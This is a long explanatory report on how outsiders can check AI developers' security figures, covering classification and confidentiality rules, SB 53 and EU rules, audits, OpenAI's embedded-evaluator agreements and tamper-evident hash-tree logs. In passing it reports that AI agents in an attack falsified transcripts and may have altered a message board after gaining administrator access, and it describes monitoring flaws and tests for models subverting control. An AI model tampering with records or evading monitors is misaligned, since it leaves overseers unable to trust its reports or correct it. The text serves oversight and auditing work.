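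They still called the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI had brought them in during its own investigation, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and enabled them to analyze the transcripts much faster. Nine OpenAI researchers had answered their questions in some depth during an unusually busy period.

The changes between drafts support both views. After two days, the investigators could not draw any confident conclusions. After four days, they had transcripts covering only about 30 percent of the attack and did not yet know that agents had falsified some of them. They learned this on the third visit, which OpenAI had not originally planned and which their agreement did not require.

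## What if the records are classified or confidential?

OpenAI let its outside investigators read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts but did not let them publish everything they learned. Other records that could confirm a security figure may also be secret, and who can release them depends on why they are secret.

| Reason for secrecy | What it covers | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Government classification | Government information whose release could damage national security | The agency that classified it, or a higher official |
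| Trade secrets | Valuable business information, such as training methods | The company, though a court or regulator can sometimes override it |
| Legal privilege | Confidential communications with lawyers, and some work done for them | The company, though a court can reject the claim |
| Customer privacy | Names, prompts and other personal data in logs | The customer, though a court can sometimes order disclosure |
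| Operational secrecy | Details of defences, such as the schedule of sweeps | The company |

### What "classified" means

A company can't classify its own records. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) set out a uniform American system for classifying information. According to The IT Law Wiki, the order lets the President, the Vice President, agency heads and other officials whom the President designates classify information. They can do so only if the federal government owns, produces or controls the information and they decide that its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security.

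A developer's visitor log or attack tally would not ordinarily be classified. An intelligence agency's tip about a spy in the building could be, and so could records of the developer's work for the government. When a developer describes its records as "classified", a verifier can ask which agency classified them. If none did, the accurate word is "confidential".

In the main disclosures of 2026, the companies withheld information mostly by choice. OpenAI cut material from the investigators' August report, and Anthropic left details out of its public roadmap. Neither company needed a government's permission to withhold this information, or would need it to publish it.

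Legal privilege is different from ordinary confidentiality. OpenAI said it hired experts including CrowdStrike to assist its outside lawyers. Under American law, a company that does this may be able to keep the experts' report out of a lawsuit. It may also be reluctant to show the report to an auditor, because sharing a privileged document may end the privilege. But privilege generally protects communications, not the facts behind them. A server log of a break-in does not become privileged because a lawyer has read it, so an auditor who can't get the report can still ask for the log.

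Privacy is a different problem because the company is protecting someone else's information. An auditor can often work from logs in which the company has replaced customers' names with codes. Each customer has to keep the same code throughout, or the auditor can't tell one customer with forty requests from forty customers with one each.

### When secrecy is justified

Some details would help an attacker. Guidelines from the Department of Justice (2023) on delaying news of cyberattacks give several examples. If intruders used a software flaw that nobody has fixed, describing the attack could lead to more attacks. An announcement could also expose a confidential source or warn suspects that the police are about to arrest them.

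Even a count published without details can reveal something to intruders. Suppose a group breaks into a developer's systems five times in a year, and the developer announces that it found three intrusions in total. The group now knows that the developer missed at least two of its break-ins. If the developer announces that it found none, any group that broke in knows it wasn't detected.

Classification and confidentiality are better reasons for delaying or rounding a figure than for never publishing it. The Department of Justice expects that companies can typically describe a serious incident "at a level of generality" that poses no substantial risk.

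### How secrecy can hide a bad number

A rule that keeps security records confidential can protect a defence, but it can also conceal a failure. For example, a developer might carry out twelve sweeps for hidden devices and find some in two of them, then publish the number of sweeps but withhold the findings as "security-sensitive". The findings may really be sensitive, but they are also embarrassing, and outsiders can't tell why the developer withheld them.

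A developer can make its secrecy more credible by deciding what to withhold before it knows the results. If it reported finding no devices last year but declines to comment this year, readers will reasonably suspect that it found one. They can infer nothing from its silence if it has always withheld the number.

Governments face a similar temptation. Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010, a year after the executive order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. More troubling, a new federal accounting standard permits agencies to modify their public financial statements to protect classified programs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Financial Accounts May Be “Modified” to Shield Classified Programs*. The CIA supported the standard, arguing that national security takes precedence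 over financial statements. The Pentagon's Office of Inspector General called the approach improper, unwise and unnecessary, and warned that it "jeopardizes the financial statements' usefulness".

The inspector general's objection would apply at least as strongly to a developer's security figures. Readers can tell when a number has been blacked out, but not when it has been altered. Once they know that a company may alter some of its figures, they have less reason to believe the rest.

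### How an auditor can work with secret records

Suppose an intelligence agency tips off a developer about a hidden device, and the developer later reports twelve sweeps and one device found. The tip is classified, but the sweep reports are only confidential. An auditor could still check the figure in four steps.

The first is to find people who are allowed to read the records. For the sweep reports, the auditor can sign a nondisclosure agreement with the developer. For the tip, the auditor needs an inspector with a security clearance, which only the government can grant. The inspector normally also needs an official reason to see that document, so the agency could refuse access even if the developer were willing to cooperate.

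Next, the reviewers read the material on the developer's premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing the most sensitive information with only part of the audit team, on site and under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement. The classified tip may have to stay in a government-approved room. This arrangement makes leaks less likely, but it lets the developer choose what to show the reviewers. They should therefore build their own list of sweeps from another source, such as the contractor's invoices, and note the date and reference number of every report they read so that a later auditor could ask for the same reports.

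The auditor then writes a secret annex, which gives the location and result of each sweep, and a public summary, which gives the total, the period and the auditor's conclusion. Brundage and colleagues would send the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. The tip would probably need a separate annex, since board members may not have clearances.

Finally, the auditor tells the public what is missing and whether it matters. Under *Reporting Confidential or Sensitive Information*, a standard from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, auditors should disclose that they left something out and explain why. They should also consider whether the omission could distort the results or conceal improper or illegal practices, and reword the report if readers might otherwise draw the wrong conclusion. In the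 example, if the developer had made the auditor leave out any mention of the device, "we confirmed twelve sweeps" would be true but misleading. The auditor could fairly write, "We confirmed twelve sweeps and have omitted what they found." The investigators at OpenAI made this kind of statement in August.

GAO's handling of classified audits shows how much an auditor can publish. A GAO official told the Federation of American Scientists (2015) that the agency usually tries to issue a public version of a classified report with the classified material removed. GAO also lists the titles of most of its restricted reports. One entry in GAO's *Restricted Reports*, dated December 5, 2019, has a title stating that past American involvement made Russia's nuclear material more secure but that little is known about the current situation. Readers of the list can't see the report, but they know it exists,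 when GAO finished it, and roughly what it concluded.

GAO has said that its list leaves out titles that deal primarily with an intelligence agency. The official expected there to be fewer than a handful of these a year. An AI developer could similarly publish the titles and dates of its security reviews and state how many it had left off.

The public still has to trust the auditor. People usually check an expert's work by repeating it, but *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that exact repetition may not be feasible when it would reveal sensitive information or company secrets. A second auditor with the same access could check the first, but then more people would see the records.

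Sometimes the developer itself lacks access. The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessors can be particularly helpful in classified areas, where developers may not have the necessary data or expertise. A government laboratory might test whether a model can produce classified facts about weapons and tell the developer only that the model passed. If the developer then publishes the result, it is vouching for a test it can't fully examine.

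### What California requires

California's AI transparency law, SB 53, makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new model. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the character of each redaction, justify it, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

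A good description of a redaction would let readers judge whether it affects a figure. If a developer writes "We removed the names of two security contractors", for example, readers can infer that the figure is probably unaffected. They can't judge this from "We removed sensitive information", but the law may sometimes permit a description that vague, because the developer has to describe a redaction only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction".

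The duty also applies only to documents that a developer publishes to comply with that part of the law, so a voluntary blog post about blocked attacks could leave things out without any explanation. The redaction clause requires the developer to keep the full version but doesn't give anyone a right to read it, so an investigator would need some other legal power to demand it.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services and exempts those reports from public records requests. The office or the state's attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

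From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also publish an annual report with anonymized, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. This could give the public a figure that no developer compiled, though developers would still have supplied much of the underlying information. Readers won't be able to use it to check any one developer's count, because the report won't identify companies.

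### What the European Union requires

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires authorities to protect confidential information without letting this hinder enforcement. A critique on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the rule favours companies in practice. A company can claim a trade secret with little evidence, and the claim alone is often enough to obstruct access.

More recent rules partly address that complaint. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) covers evaluations of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, and proceedings that could lead to fines. Once the Commission opens such proceedings, it may require whoever supplied a document to justify every claim of confidentiality in it, provide a redacted copy, and briefly describe each redaction. If the supplier doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the information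 as not confidential.

The Commission can also overrule a claim, either because the information isn't secret or because an overriding interest favors disclosure. It must first give the supplier a week to object. If the supplier objects, the Commission can issue a decision with its reasons and disclose the information at least a week after notifying the supplier.

These powers are stronger than California's in one important way, because the Commission already holds the full document and can judge for itself whether a redaction is justified. However, a redaction has to be justified only if the Commission asks, whereas California's duty to explain applies automatically. The European procedure is also meant mainly to let an accused developer see the evidence against it, not to inform the public.

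The accused developer's own staff receive only redacted versions of the documents that the Commission cites in its preliminary findings. A small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may normally read the whole file unredacted, sometimes only at the Commission's premises. They may not tell the developer what the redacted parts contain. Auditors of security figures could use the same arrangement when a record contains another company's secrets.

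The regulation allows the Commission to require a developer, during an evaluation, to disable logging that would record how the Commission's evaluators used the model. An auditor who later found a gap in the developer's logs would need to ask whether the Commission had ordered it before treating it as suspicious.

### When a government can delay the news of a breach

In the United States, companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is *material*, meaning important to investors. They don't have to give technical details that would impede their response. The rule doesn't apply to privately held developers that don't report to the SEC.

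The US Attorney General can delay disclosure if it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and a second can add up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add a final 60 days, but only for national security. Any delay beyond 120 days in total needs an order from the SEC.

A company can't delay disclosure on its own authority, but it can request a delay, normally through the FBI. The Department of Justice considers whether the announcement would be dangerous, which is harder to show than that the attack was dangerous. The department may also delay only part of the disclosure. For example, a company might have to reveal when an attack happened but could wait to explain how.

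In 2025, the department allowed F5, an American company that sells products for managing and securing internet traffic, to delay disclosing an intrusion. CyberScoop, which attributed the attack to a nation-state, reported that F5 learned of it on August 9 and disclosed it in October. F5 (2025) stated in its filing that the department decided on September 12 that a delay was warranted. Readers could therefore learn afterwards that the government had approved the delay, and when.

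Outsiders can't easily learn how often the Justice Department delays disclosures. Matthew Olsen, the official then responsible for these decisions, said in 2024 that the department had done so "on a number of occasions", but gave no figure. The disclosure rule also has opponents, who have petitioned the SEC to rescind it. The SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* (2025) lists responses to the petition, including one from the National Association of Manufacturers and another from a group of consumer and privacy organizations.

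Suppose a listed AI developer publishes its third-quarter incident count while disclosure of one incident is lawfully delayed. Including the incident would hint at it, but omitting it would mislead readers who take the count as complete. The developer could postpone the figure, or state every quarter that its totals exclude any incident whose disclosure the government has delayed. It would then need to correct the third-quarter total once the delay ends, because adding the incident to the fourth-quarter total would put it in the wrong period.

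## What can an auditor with inside access check?

What readers can learn from an auditor with access to a developer's confidential records depends on what the developer hired the auditor to examine. Many companies that sell software to businesses already pay outsiders to audit their security, but those audits rarely cover the figures the companies publish.

### What security certificates cover

ISO 27001 is an international standard for information security management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and routines an organization uses to identify and address its security risks. An outside certification body checks that the organization has such a system and follows it. A certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter checks in between. The organization chooses the scope, so a certificate might cover the team that runs a chatbot but not the laboratory where researchers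 train new models.

Accounting firms write SOC 2 reports under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The firm examines a company's *controls*, which are measures such as requiring a manager to approve each new account. A Type I report gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months, and lists the tests and any failures. Companies usually show these reports only to customers who agree to keep them confidential.

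Suppose a company requires an outside firm to sweep the executive floor for listening devices every month. An ISO 27001 auditor might check that the company had considered the risk of eavesdropping and put somebody in charge of it. For a Type I report, an accountant would read the written procedure. For a Type II report, the accountant might ask for the sweep reports from three of the twelve months, and the control would probably pass if all three existed. The accountant would have no reason to count all the sweeps, so a company that did 12 could get a clean report and still tell the public that it did 24.

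A SOC 2 audit comes slightly closer to checking an attack tally, because an accountant who tests how a company handles alerts samples from a list of them and must first check that the list is accurate and complete enough for that purpose. But the accountant's opinion is still about whether staff handled alerts as the company said they would. Neither ISO 27001 nor SOC 2 requires anyone to test a published sweep count or attack tally.

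A developer can ask an accounting firm to check a figure separately. The firm can examine a single published claim and give an opinion on it, or it can carry out checks agreed in advance and report what it found without giving an opinion. In the second case, readers have to judge whether the checks were enough.

### Four levels of assurance

*Assurance* is how much confidence an audit justifies in a claim. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit of an AI company deserves.

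They describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier developers in general. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system's properties. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, for technical and organizational reasons.

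Auditors could rule out being deceived by the company about something significant only at AAL-4. An auditor at AAL-2 who finds an invoice for every reported sweep has good evidence that nobody miscounted, but weaker evidence that the company didn't forge the invoices with its contractor's help. The contractor would be taking a serious risk by helping, though.

Brundage and colleagues warn that some audit conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems change constantly. They recommend periodic deep reviews of slow-moving things such as governance, extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of settings that change quickly. Some security figures stay accurate longer than others. A correct count of 24 sweeps in 2026 will still be correct in 2030, but a finding that a safeguard works may be out of date after the next software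 update.

### Auditing three claims

Consider an invented example in which a developer announces at the end of the year that it carried out 24 sweeps of its offices, rewrote its protocol for handling model weights on March 1, and blocked 9,000 attacks. Before looking at any records, the auditor should get the developer to define each term in writing, so that nobody can adjust a definition later to fit the results.

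| Claim | Records to request | People to interview |
|---|---|---|
| 24 sweeps in a year | The contractor's invoices and reports, payments to other security firms, the landlord's visitor records, files on any device found | The contractor's technicians, the facilities manager, a night guard, whoever compiled the total |
| Protocol rewritten on March 1 | Both versions of the text, the approval decision, notices to staff, software change records, exceptions granted since | The author, the person who approved it, an engineer who built the safeguard, a researcher who has to follow it |
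| 9,000 attacks blocked | The raw list of blocked requests, the model's responses, each version of the detector and its threshold, customer complaints | The analysts who classify cases, the engineer who sets the threshold, the support staff who handle complaints |

The list includes junior staff because managers may know what the policy says without knowing whether people follow it. A researcher might tell the auditor, for example, that they first heard of the March protocol in May, which the signed approval wouldn't show. The auditor should choose interviewees from a full staff list rather than from names the developer suggests, and then check their answers against records.

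To check the sweeps, the auditor asks the contractor directly for every invoice from the year, so that the developer cannot remove any. Suppose the contractor sends 27. Two are cancellation fees, and one is for a return visit to finish a floor that the technicians had run out of time to search. The remaining 24 match the claim. With so few sweeps, the auditor can read all 24 reports instead of a sample, and use the landlord's visitor records to confirm that the technicians came.

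The auditor then searches the developer's payments for other firms that do this kind of work. This search could miss a sweep that the developer's outside lawyers arranged and paid for, so the auditor should ask about those too. Suppose the auditor finds no other sweeps, but the reports show that 18 of the 24 covered only the boardroom. The strongest sentence the auditor could sign would be something like: "During the year, the company carried out 24 sweeps, as it defines them, of which 18 covered only the boardroom, and we found no evidence of any others." The auditor would need a separate test to say how likely the sweeps were to find a device.

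The protocol's approval record and the emails to staff can show when the developer adopted the new text. To find out when staff began following it, the auditor can compare what they did before and after. Suppose the old protocol let one engineer copy model weights alone, and the new one requires a colleague's approval. The auditor takes the access records directly from the storage systems and counts the copies. In February, engineers made 52 copies, all without approval. In March, they made 19 without approval, the last on March 11, and 41 with approval, the first on March 12.

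This is good evidence that the safeguard started working on about March 12, but only on the systems whose records the auditor read. To look for others, the auditor could make a separate list from the cloud provider's bills, which should show all the storage the developer rents, and from equipment records for any machines the developer owns. If these show nine systems, and the access records from all nine show the same change, the auditor could sign this statement: "The company approved a new protocol on March 1, and its approval requirement began working on about March 12 on all nine storage systems we identified." The developer's claim was true of the written protocol, but the safeguard started working about eleven days later.

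To check the attack tally, the auditor first writes a new query to count the blocked requests in the raw logs, instead of reusing the developer's. If this also gives 9,000, the auditor draws 300 at random and reads each request along with the model's response, if any. Suppose 267 are attacks that received no answer, 21 are ordinary customer requests, and 12 are attacks that the model answered despite the "blocked" label. If the rest of the list is similar, the developer blocked about 8,000 attacks. Allowing for sampling error, the number is probably between 7,600 and 8,300 (95 percent confidence).

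The auditor therefore can't confirm 9,000 blocked attacks. The developer could lower the figure, or keep it and call the items "flagged requests", which would be accurate but less impressive. The most the auditor could say about the original claim is, "We estimate that about 8,000 of the 9,000 requests counted were attacks, as the company defines them, and received no answer." The auditor should add that the number of missed attacks is unknown, unless the audit included planted attacks. If the developer changed its detection threshold during the year, the auditor should also take separate samples from before and after the change, since the share of false alarms may differ.

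### Three weeks inside OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly examined AI models, not the records of the companies that built them. In November 2025, OpenAI described three forms of outside assessment: independent tests of dangerous capabilities, reviews of its methods, and experts trying models on tasks from their own fields. None of these would show whether a security count was correct.

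In February 2026, METR began a pilot study of the AI agents that developers use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR could question what it received, but what an auditor can check this way still depends heavily on what the company provides.

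OpenAI then let outside evaluators examine its system for monitoring its own models. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher from July 21 to August 11, 2026. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the devices OpenAI issued to them never left the building. The review was separate from the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, although the two overlapped.

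The researchers found several gaps in the monitoring. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which came out on October 22, about ten weeks after the pilot ended. OpenAI also had the right to remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it removed. The August investigation was more open in this respect because its investigators could say whether the cuts mattered.

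METR and Redwood Research wanted the pilot to show what deep access to a company's internal systems could look like. They did not present it as a public audit and said it was not intended to provide full transparency about OpenAI's monitoring, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. They said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent. It would be unfair to fault the pilot for failing to reassure outsiders, or for OpenAI to cite it as reassurance.

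OpenAI told the two organizations that it had since fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified this. Checking a fix should usually be easier than finding the flaw, because an evaluator can repeat the test that exposed it. Until someone does, OpenAI's claim has the same weakness as an unaudited revision date. The evaluators assessed the system as it was on or before July 21, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked, so by October the published summary described a system that had changed.

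### The agreements of November 2026

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their staff would become *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to some of its staff, systems and records.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months and investigate whether models try to subvert OpenAI's methods for aligning and controlling them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also reached a preliminary agreement with METR on another assessment of its monitoring.

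Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation, and plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings. The article gives no duration for the work by METR or Goodfire.

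All four projects examine how models behave and whether safeguards catch misbehaviour. No one has announced a plan to count office sweeps or reread a sample of blocked attacks. Two parts of the work could help readers judge a security figure. If METR measures how often OpenAI's monitors miss misbehaviour, readers can better estimate how many incidents a published total leaves out. Apollo Research will test the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. That claim is in effect a count of zero and, like a sweep that found nothing, could mean either that nothing happened or that nothing was detected.

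The developer keeps considerable control over what the evaluators see. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which cites TechCrunch, reports that Apollo Research's access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff can request more access and that OpenAI will decide. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

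### What the evaluators can publish

Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. These terms protect the conclusions better than the evidence. In the attack example, the developer could let the auditor publish the estimate of "about 8,000" but remove the sample results that readers would need to check it.

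The terms are stricter for what employees say. Apollo Research can't publish information from its discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring tool was switched off for a week, Apollo Research would need either OpenAI's confirmation or evidence such as a log showing the gap before it could publish that. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the statement, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

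It is reasonable to treat such remarks carefully, because employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours. But an auditor could normally report that employees contradicted their managers without settling who was right. Under these terms, the company being assessed has a say in whether the public learns what its staff said.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction matters because most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal research model. If Transluce found a serious problem in a similar model, the public would not see the result. Transluce will still give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

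### Does this amount to employee-level access?

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Critics interviewed in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) agree. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of them could read Slack, the staff's internal messaging tool.

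Von Arx's point that employees help evaluators find their blind spots applies directly to security figures. The auditor of the 24 sweeps might never think to ask about a device that a cleaner found between two sweeps, but a guard might mention it. Messages between employees could be even more useful, because people wrote them before they knew that an auditor would be interested.

If an OpenAI employee whom the company has not approved contacts Apollo Research, the evaluators must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That could discourage employees with something awkward to report. Some employees may already be nervous. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) took the company's dismissals as a sign that AI labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

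Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on an approved list. An evaluator may see very sensitive material and still not be free to choose what else to look at. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

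Mother Jones was more dismissive, arguing that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much or let it set different terms for each assessor. It also noted that OpenAI itself had acknowledged that METR's alignment assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) had made a similar complaint in September about the limits on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

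Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements, since no one had forced OpenAI to choose credible evaluators, but thought they fell short of Altman's promise. He also noted that OpenAI linked the program to its commitments under the White House Accord, an agreement between AI companies and the US government, without mentioning Altman's promise. Judging by the published terms, he seems right. The agreements are a substantial improvement on testing finished models from outside, but they don't provide employee-level access.

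### Anthropic and the other developers

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators with employee-level access before OpenAI made its own pledge, and Mowshowitz describes Altman's promise as a response to that commitment. METR has since published an assessment of how Anthropic uses AI to develop new models faster, which NPR says prompted concern about how close companies are to AI that can build more powerful AI on its own. METR had also agreed to investigate the break-ins by Claude.

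This is real outside scrutiny, but Anthropic does not appear to have matched OpenAI and its assessors, who had published a list of embedded evaluators with their terms by late November. OpenAI had therefore disclosed more details that outsiders can check, although it drew more criticism because critics had terms to examine.

Leaders of other companies have publicly supported the idea. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), links to statements by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, as well as statements from Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies led by Musk, Hassabis and Nadella do not appear to have announced comparable agreements since. Google and Meta took part in METR's pilot, but it began months before the September pledges.

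### Independence and the fear of leaks

More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, which appeared six days after Altman's promise. They include Geoffrey Hinton, a 2024 Nobel laureate in physics, and several people who work for evaluators, including Transluce's chief executive. The letter sets out five broad conditions for credible evaluations: independence from the developer, a range of evaluators and viewpoints, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees. Some of its specific demands can be compared with what OpenAI agreed to in November.

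| What the letter asks for | What OpenAI agreed to |
|---|---|
| The same systems and data as senior staff who assess similar risks | Selected models and records, with OpenAI deciding on requests for more |
| Candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff | Apollo Research may speak to approved employees and ask for others |
| Time-limited redaction, only to protect certain critical interests | OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |
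| Prompt, unfiltered communication with the board | Transluce may take concerns directly to the board committee |
| No payment that depends on the findings | Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides workspace |

The agreements are strongest on money and on contact with the board. The biggest gap is in redaction. The letter would allow redaction to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. The phrase "other non-public information" could cover almost anything that an embedded evaluator learns. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, which should deter OpenAI from overusing them.

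Some people object to giving evaluators as much access as the letter demands. The Straits Times reported that developers worry evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. The worry is reasonable, because METR worked with four competing developers in a single pilot, and evaluators compete with those developers for staff. Escorts and company devices can prevent evaluators from taking files, but evaluators could still remember the ideas they saw.

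Some protections limit this risk without letting the developer shape the findings. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. OpenAI can also screen Transluce's embedded staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* commits Apollo to exclude anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms to prevent developers from shopping around for a favourable auditor.

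Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development, and that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. Apollo Research would benefit from greater demand for embedded evaluators, but the argument holds up well because the attack took place during internal testing.

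Fear of leaks is a weaker reason to restrict an audit of security figures than an audit of unreleased models. An auditor can check how many security sweeps a company ran without learning anything about how it trains its models. Logs of blocked attacks are more sensitive, but the auditor can read them on site and take away only the totals. A developer can reasonably limit which researchers may discuss an unreleased model, but it has much less reason to choose which security guards an auditor may interview.

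## Can cryptography or hardware make the records verifiable?

An auditor who reads a developer's logs in December can't tell whether someone edited them in July. Cryptography can detect such an edit with little effort if outsiders received a short summary of the log before the edit. More demanding methods could prove that a published count matches a secret log, or show which software produced the count.

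### Building a tamper-evident log

The hashes that reveal changes to a policy page can also reveal changes to a log. A good *cryptographic hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string, typically 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A developer can therefore give outsiders the hash of its log, keep the log secret, and prove later that it hasn't changed.

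The developer should add random characters to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who suspected that an entry read "May 4, device found" could hash those words and look for a match.

If the developer publishes only one hash of the whole log, an outsider needs the whole log to check a single entry. A *hash tree*, also called a Merkle tree, avoids this. Suppose the log has eight entries. The developer hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash remains, called the *root*.

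```
                    root
               /            \
          H1234              H5678
         /     \            /     \
       H12     H34        H56     H78
      /  \    /  \       /  \    /  \
     H1  H2  H3  H4     H5  H6  H7  H8
```

The developer gives the root to outsiders. Suppose entry 3 records a sweep that found a hidden device. To prove that the log included it, the developer shows an auditor the entry and the hashes H4, H12 and H5678. The auditor hashes the entry to get H3, combines it with H4 to get H34, combines that with H12 to get H1234, and combines that with H5678. If the result matches the root, the entry was in the log when the developer gave out the root. The auditor learns nothing about the contents of the other seven entries.

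Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of about a million entries needs about 20 hashes per proof, and one with an entry for each of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched would need 29. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) compared their tree with a hash chain, an older design that links each entry to the one before. To prove that a log of 80 million events contains a particular event, a chain might need 800 megabytes, whereas their tree needed three kilobytes.

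The developer can also prove that a later log only adds to an earlier one. Suppose the log grows from eight entries in July to twelve in August. The August tree has the whole July tree as its left branch and the four new entries as its right branch. The auditor already has the July root, so the developer supplies only the hash of the right branch. The auditor hashes the two together and checks that the result matches the August root. It would not match if someone had removed the sweep in entry 3 after July.

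Logs of other sizes need a few more hashes. *RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives an example in which a log grows from three entries to seven and the proof takes four hashes. *RFC 9162* specifies Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. According to *Right to History* (2026), which applies the same method to AI agents' actions, Certificate Transparency now protects billions of certificates.

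Processing speed is not much of an obstacle to tamper-evident logging. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, fast enough to log 481 million entries in a little over three days. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports more than 130,000 entries a second from a design for small connected devices.

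A tamper-evident log can also allow entries to be deleted for privacy. Crosby and Wallach describe how to delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that nobody deleted anything else. A developer could erase customers' requests after six months without raising suspicion about the rest of the log, but an auditor could no longer read them.

Such a log would have helped the investigators at OpenAI, who could not rule out that agents had altered the message board before the company copied it. If OpenAI had logged each message and sent a new root outside the company every minute, the investigators could have checked the copy against roots from before the agents gained administrator access. This check would have revealed changes to messages logged before that point, but agents could still have corrupted later ones.

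### Why outsiders must compare roots

A dishonest developer could keep two logs, giving an auditor the root of one with eleven sweeps and customers the root of one with ten. Each group would receive valid proofs and have no reason to suspect that another log exists. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log operator can get around their checks this way. They leave the remedy outside their specification and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

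People who receive roots can catch this by comparing them. Two different roots for a log of the same length, both signed by the developer, are strong evidence of cheating. Crosby and Wallach suggest that recipients pass roots among themselves, or that whoever keeps the log publishes each root where everyone will see the same one. An outsider who collects and compares roots is called a *witness*. Witnesses don't need to see any entries, so a university or even a rival developer could be one without learning the developer's secrets.

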